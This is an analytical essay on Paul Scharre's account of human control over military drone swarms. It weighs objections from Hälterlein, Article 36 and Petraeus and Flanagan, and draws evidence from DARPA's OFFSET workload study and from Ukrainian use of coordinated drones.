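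Scharre argues that machines can often take over the first role and may do it better, but that the other two are much harder to automate. He calls the combination of human and machine "centaur warfighting". His model for it is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Software tracks the incoming rounds and marks off the sky around friendly aircraft, and a person checks each target before the system fires.

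Drones in a swarm coordinate their own movements, so almost by definition people no longer serve as essential operators. People can still exercise moral judgment and stop an attack, but both are harder than they were over Kosovo, where one officer was watching one missile. Nobody could do the same for forty drones reaching their targets at once. Scharre acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote, saying that the pressures that lead militaries to automate a weapon could also make it harder for people to act as moral agents or fail-safes.

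Scharre supports his case for the human as a fail-safe by citing the US Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were in the loop both times and did not prevent the mistakes, but they were able to halt the system afterwards. He fears that a fully autonomous weapon with a similar fault could have kept firing until it ran out of ammunition.

For a swarm, the equivalent would be an order for the whole group to stop, since taking over a single drone can be dangerous. The order can't reach a swarm that has lost its link, so the drones would also need a rule for when to stop by themselves.

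### What the 2015 primer requires

In March 2015 Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later handled the update of Directive 3000.09, tried to write a usable definition of meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives it three components. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give people effective control over its use.

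Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires every shot but has no meaningful control, because they know nothing about the targets or the consequences. By the same reasoning, one well-informed order to a swarm might give a human more control than a hundred hurried clicks on blurry images.

The primer also allows for control at different levels. When soldiers enter a building, one commander has set the rules of engagement, another has authorized the mission, and each soldier decides when to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre regard all of these decisions as meaningful. With automated defenses against missiles, people exercise control by setting the rules, switching the system on and supervising it, without approving each shot. A commander could control a swarm in the same way.

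The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of critics of autonomous weapons, had proposed a stricter standard, under which commanders would need full awareness of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that this would rule out weapons as old as the sling, since nobody can recall a stone after releasing it. They argue that people can control a weapon they can't recall if they understand how it will behave.

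That reply works better for a stone or a missile than for a swarm. Unlike a stone, a swarm can look for other targets, and it may search for a long time and meet things its commander never considered. If its behavior is also hard to predict, the commander lacks the understanding that is supposed to make up for being unable to stop it. Horowitz and Scharre do recognize the new danger that a single failure in autonomous weapons could lead to attacks on many wrong targets.

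Scharre seems to want more than the primer requires. In *Robotics revolutionary* (2017), the main part of his interview with Roth, he considers an armed robot that finds and destroys targets where nobody can check on it or stop it. He says this might have military advantages but is "probably not a good idea" because the risk is so high. His definition of control does not include the ability to stop an attack, but he is reluctant to do without that ability.

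In a statement to UN delegates that April, CNAS (2015) said its points described how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. The primer also did not propose a treaty. In *Remarks to UN on Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2017) told delegates that the choice of term mattered less than understanding why humans should be involved in using force.

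### How his view has changed

Between 2015 and 2023, Scharre became less confident that people would keep improving machines' decisions, but he still thought some decisions might belong to people anyway.

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that machines were "brittle", meaning they fail badly outside the conditions they were built for, while people adapt. His early confidence in human judgment rested partly on chess, where he noted that the best play came from humans and computers working together. He expected people to command at the mission level and wrote that "human judgment will always be required in combat".

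A year later, Scharre qualified the comparison in a footnote to the 2016 report. He wrote that in games where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected this to become true of slower games as computers improved, until people added nothing however much time they had. He saw the same pattern in defenses against missile attacks that come too fast for human operators.

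In a 2021 interview with Metis, Scharre still saw "enormous value" in keeping humans in the loop and thought the military benefits of fully autonomous weapons were "probably overstated". He reasoned that people need little time to verify a target, so removing them gains little. But he also thought it quite likely that militaries would slowly expand the area in which they leave control to machines.

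In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre writes that people would set a swarm's goals, supervise it and perhaps intervene, but would effectively hand over the execution to AI. He notes that armies have squads, platoons and companies because a commander can manage only a few subordinates. AI would not need those levels, and they might even hinder it. This leaves less room for people in the middle of a hierarchy than his 2015 article did.

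He also writes that the centaur model may stop working as machines improve. He then describes the "shepherd model" of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, in which machines are the experts and people oversee them. Scharre doubts that this would be simple, because if fighting became too fast for people to follow, they might lose the ability to control escalation or end a war when they chose. He thinks such a change is unlikely in the near or medium term and would probably take decades.

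In *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, a June 2023 U.S. Army War College podcast with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Scharre said that in chess the human player no longer adds any value and "just gets in the way". He said people should use whichever performs better, human or machine, for some tasks. He asked whether other tasks should be left to humans even if machines could do them. He called decisions about the use of force "the essence of the military profession" and asked which of them military professionals should remain responsible for.

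## Objections to Scharre's view and what tests of supervised swarms show

Scharre wants people to command a swarm at the level of the mission. This gives them real control only if the swarm stays within the limits they set, one order counts as control over the strikes that follow from it, and the person in charge can keep up with events. Critics dispute all three points. Tests can provide some evidence about whether the swarm stays within its limits and whether the person in charge can keep up, but whether one order is enough is largely a legal and moral question.

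### Unpredictable group behavior

The German media scholar Jens Hälterlein argues in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025) that a robot swarm modeled on nature inherits nature's risks along with its advantages. Because the drones react to one another, a small change in one can have a much larger effect on the group. Failures can come from the drones' interactions, an operator's commands, or surroundings the designers did not foresee. Even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on how the swarm starts out.

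He concludes that neither a human on the loop nor programming in advance can eliminate the risk of attacks that nobody intended. A supervisor may be too slow, and stepping in has uncertain effects of its own, so it may produce the behavior the supervisor wanted to prevent. The controllers at Camp Roberts faced this problem on a small scale when they refused to take over a drone in mid-swarm.

Hälterlein also considers the choice between human control and machine autonomy misleading. The operator and the swarm respond to each other, so he describes the human as one node in a network rather than someone who rules the swarm from above. He wants to rethink the laws of war accordingly. This may well be a good description of how people and swarms interact, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. Scharre's idea of the human as a moral agent keeps human control distinct from machine autonomy,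 so a person still has to answer for the attack.

Scharre already concedes much of the objection that swarms are unpredictable. His best reply is probably that no weapon could meet a standard of zero risk, and that limits on area and time work even on an unpredictable swarm. A drone that checks its own position and turns back at a boundary will stay inside it no matter what the other drones do. But such limits don't determine which targets the drones choose inside the boundary, or how many of them attack the same target. A boundary also works only if the drone knows its own position, which is harder when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

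Hälterlein's objection applies most strongly to emergent coordination and least to central planning, because he reserves the word "swarm" for self-organized groups.

Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. In *Swarm Robotics*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) found that there seemed to be no general method for relating the rules each robot follows to what the group does. Testers therefore have to run the swarm to see how it behaves.

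Suppose a supervised swarm completes 100 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 percent, the chance of this happening would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. This result is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3 percent, but showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Either result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones.

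### Who keeps the overall view

Hälterlein also quotes an older, milder warning from *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000) by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose history of warfare Scharre borrowed. They cautioned against copying animal swarms too closely. Ants and bees lack "topsight", an overall view of the situation, and a military swarm without it might act inefficiently or fail to decide at all. Arquilla and Ronfeldt doubted that real swarm forces should be fully autonomous and wrote that someone must "retain topsight".

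Scharre can accept nearly all of this, since he expects robot swarms to work under human direction. In practice, though, a commander's overall view depends on receiving reports, and one attraction of the decentralized models is that the drones need to send so little. If the link to the commander fails, the drones could still assemble a shared picture among themselves, but the commander would not have that topsight.

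Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a clearer way to locate the human in all this. They separate three things:

- command, meaning the orders people give;
- control, in a narrower sense than in "command and control", meaning how tasks are distributed, whether through one central robot, several squad leaders or the whole swarm;
- coordination, meaning how the drones then carry out those tasks, for example by following a leader, voting or holding an auction.

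Scharre's four models combine two things that the UNIDIR scheme separates, which are who receives the orders and how the drones divide the jobs. In the UNIDIR scheme, squad leaders could receive the orders and then auction the jobs among their drones, which would make the swarm hierarchical in the first respect and consensus-based in the second. Scharre allows for mixtures, but his single scale from most to least centralized makes them look like exceptions.

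The scheme also shows how a decentralized swarm can remain under human control, since a commander could give a leaderless swarm a very narrow order, or a centrally planned swarm a very loose one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that interaction among machines may sometimes, but not inevitably, leave no human control. They call direct control of each robot in a swarm "both impossible and counterproductive" and conclude that people must increasingly direct the group as a whole, which is close to Scharre's position. They also acknowledged that few studies had looked at how people could direct a swarm effectively.

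### One order and many strikes

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can accept that nobody will steer each drone, but many demand that a person make an informed decision about each attack. Article 36, the British advocacy group that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate, has called for such control over individual attacks.

The best argument for this is that the laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both can change after launch. A commander who approves forty strikes at noon can't know who will be near the thirtieth target at half past twelve. If that strike kills a family, the commander can truthfully say that they never chose the target, and nobody else did either. The chair of a 2016 UN meeting wrote in a summary, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote, that with swarms it was "unclear how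 meaningful human control could be maintained over the use of force".

Scharre can reply, as he and Horowitz did in 2015, that people already control missile defenses without approving each shot. But incoming missiles are easy to tell apart from civilians. The reply is persuasive for a short attack on a tank column in open country and much less persuasive for a long search through a town.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan take the opposite position from the ban's supporters. In their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Autonomous Battlefield*, they write that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the control link within minutes. A request for approval may then never reach a person, and they expect the side that waits for approval to lose.

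Petraeus and Flanagan would therefore have commanders make most decisions before launch, including the area, the time limits, the permitted and prohibited targets, the conditions for aborting, and what the machines should do when they meet something unexpected. For example, a commander might let them attack armored vehicles moving within a certain corridor but require a person to confirm any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. People would monitor the mission and could call it off while communications lasted. Humans would also keep some judgments, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves political aims.

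Petraeus and Flanagan's argument weakens Scharre's 2021 claim that removing people would gain little, because how fast a person can confirm a target doesn't matter if the link is down. But the attack they describe in most detail did not need autonomy. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv attacked Russian positions using only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand, and careful planning kept them from losing anything to jamming. Petraeus and Flanagan treat this as an early stage, but it shows that people kept control in at least one well-prepared attack in a war where jamming is widespread.

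The hospital rule, which is set in advance, requires a drone to hold its fire if its link is down near a hospital. The rule protects people only if the commander is prepared to lose the target and the hospital is on the drone's map. It does nothing for a family sheltering in an unmarked cellar. In Scharre's example from the Kosovo air war, a rule written before takeoff would have spared the church only if someone had already marked it.

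An order given in advance can cover only what the commander could foresee. Counting such an order as control over a later strike therefore seems reasonable when little can have changed since it was given, but much less so when the drones search for hours. No one has proposed a precise line between these cases.

### The OFFSET workload study

The best evidence on how much one person can supervise comes from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. It began in 2017 and explored how small infantry units might use large groups of air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team's commanders at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different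 types.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the mock town. Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander decided when to start each phase. The commander could also order extra "tactics", such as inspecting a building from all sides. A central program called the dispatcher could then choose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and those vehicles planned their own routes. In an Oregon State University news article, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments.

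On the main days, from November 14 to 17, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The commanders also rated their workload as manageable, with averages ranging from about 22 to 37 out of 100 in the shifts from November 11 to 14.

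The 3.2 percent figure calls for caution because only two people took part, and both had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. Commanding through a headset is very visual work, and a fixed average can't rise when there is too much to see. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones.

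"One person" also refers only to the person giving orders to the robots. Others watched for safety problems, changed batteries and ran the dispatcher. Another OFFSET team divided the work further. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles, including a swarm commander who set objectives but did not directly command the swarm, and an operator who passed on intelligence and recommended tactics. This resembles Scharre's suggestion to divide supervision by function.

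The study did not test decisions to use force. Printed codes stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives. The robots read the codes with their cameras and looked up what each one represented, so nobody had to judge whether a figure in a doorway was armed. Robots "neutralized" hostile targets by Bluetooth. Adams and colleagues measured how busy the commanders were, but those measurements don't show whether someone that busy could make sound decisions about killing.

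ZME Science, summarizing the study, reports that commanders were overloaded often because they had to create new tactics or reconsider who was doing what, and less because of the number of robots. This supports Scharre's claim that one order takes about the same effort whatever the swarm's size. It also suggests that commanders are busiest when the plan stops working, which is probably when a decision about force would need the most thought.

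Keeping track of individual drones is much harder than giving the group an order. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its color. Viewers were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. When it had shrunk by two, they tended to report a higher workload than when it had not changed, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger swarm.

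The effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this watching. They also cite earlier research showing that the number of robots a person can supervise depends so much on the task that no single limit would be useful. For an armed swarm, the better measure would be how many decisions about force reach the person per minute, which neither study measured.

### Coordinated drones in Ukraine

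Ukrainian units have used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer to coordinate drones in combat. According to a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, they first used it about a year earlier to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. One officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with up to eight, and the company had tested it with 25.

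In a typical attack on a trench, one drone scouts and plots a route for two others carrying small bombs, which coordinate the timing of the strike with each other. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that this takes a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of the nine operators otherwise needed. The smaller crew still has one person per drone.

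Accounts differ on who authorizes the strike, or at least when. According to To Vima, the operator gives the drones a target zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator gives the command in advance or only after the drones find a target. The Decoder says the operator authorizes an attack once a target has been identified, and UNITED24 Media reports that, according to Swarmer, a human still authorizes the final strike.

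In Scharre's terms, an operator who approves an attack after the drones find a target would be in the loop, while one who approves it beforehand would be on the loop at most, and out of it if nobody could stop the attack. The company's statement suggests that approval comes after the drones find a target, but the company is describing its own product, and practice may vary between units.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes a newer Ukrainian system for cargo drones, in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for the whole group and keeps the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the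 system. Staggered takeoffs presumably help because one person can't land several drones at once.

### Whether these are true swarms

A month before the *Wall Street Journal* report, Bates and Quick (2025) wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. They say a swarm must keep a shared picture of the situation and make decisions jointly, with no central controller or lead drone whose loss would stop it. They contrast 500 drones under one operator, each attacking a nearby enemy, with 500 that agree among themselves on one target for each drone, and count only the second group as a swarm. The drones at Camp Roberts would not meet their requirements.

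Bates's definition of a swarm is strict enough to exclude Scharre's centralized and hierarchical models. She also runs a startup that licenses the kind of software she says swarms need. But distinguishing swarms from centrally controlled groups is useful, because a centrally controlled group depends heavily on its planner.

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an August article by Artem Veselov on a Ukrainian military news site, concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine has fielded autonomous swarms at scale. Veselov argues that Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but they generally follow routes assigned in advance, and there is no public evidence that they divide up targets in flight. In Ukraine, Swarmer's drones can divide up roles and adjust to losses, but only in small groups. According to Firstpost, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British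 think tank, likewise said Ukraine's drones were not yet a full swarm in the strictest sense, but he considered even limited coordination an important step.

| System | Number of drones or robots | Closest of Scharre's models |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET team studied by Adams and colleagues | 81 to 93 real, plus simulated ones | Centralized, with vehicles planning their own routes |
| Swarmer in combat | Usually 3, up to 8 | Probably consensus |
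| Ukrainian cargo drones | Several | Centralized |
| Russian Shahed raids | Hundreds | None |

The entry for Swarmer is inferred from what its drones reportedly do, because the news reports don't describe how the drones reach a decision. None of these systems clearly relies on emergent coordination, the model that worries Hälterlein most.

Scharre's definition of a swarm requires coordination and adaptation but sets no minimum size, so Swarmer's three drones probably are a swarm and a Shahed raid is not. Swarmer's drones still aren't good evidence about commanding large swarms, because the groups used in combat have been small enough for a crew of three to follow closely. Tests have used larger groups of around a hundred vehicles, but they involved no real decisions about force.

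The United States is planning for much larger numbers. Hälterlein notes that in November 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced the companies that would develop software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles. The work was part of Replicator, a program that, according to Petraeus and Flanagan, promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon has since requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in the 2027 budget. According to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), Petraeus and Flanagan responded that the money could be wasted unless the military also works out how to command what it buys. Scharre gave much the same warning in 2014.
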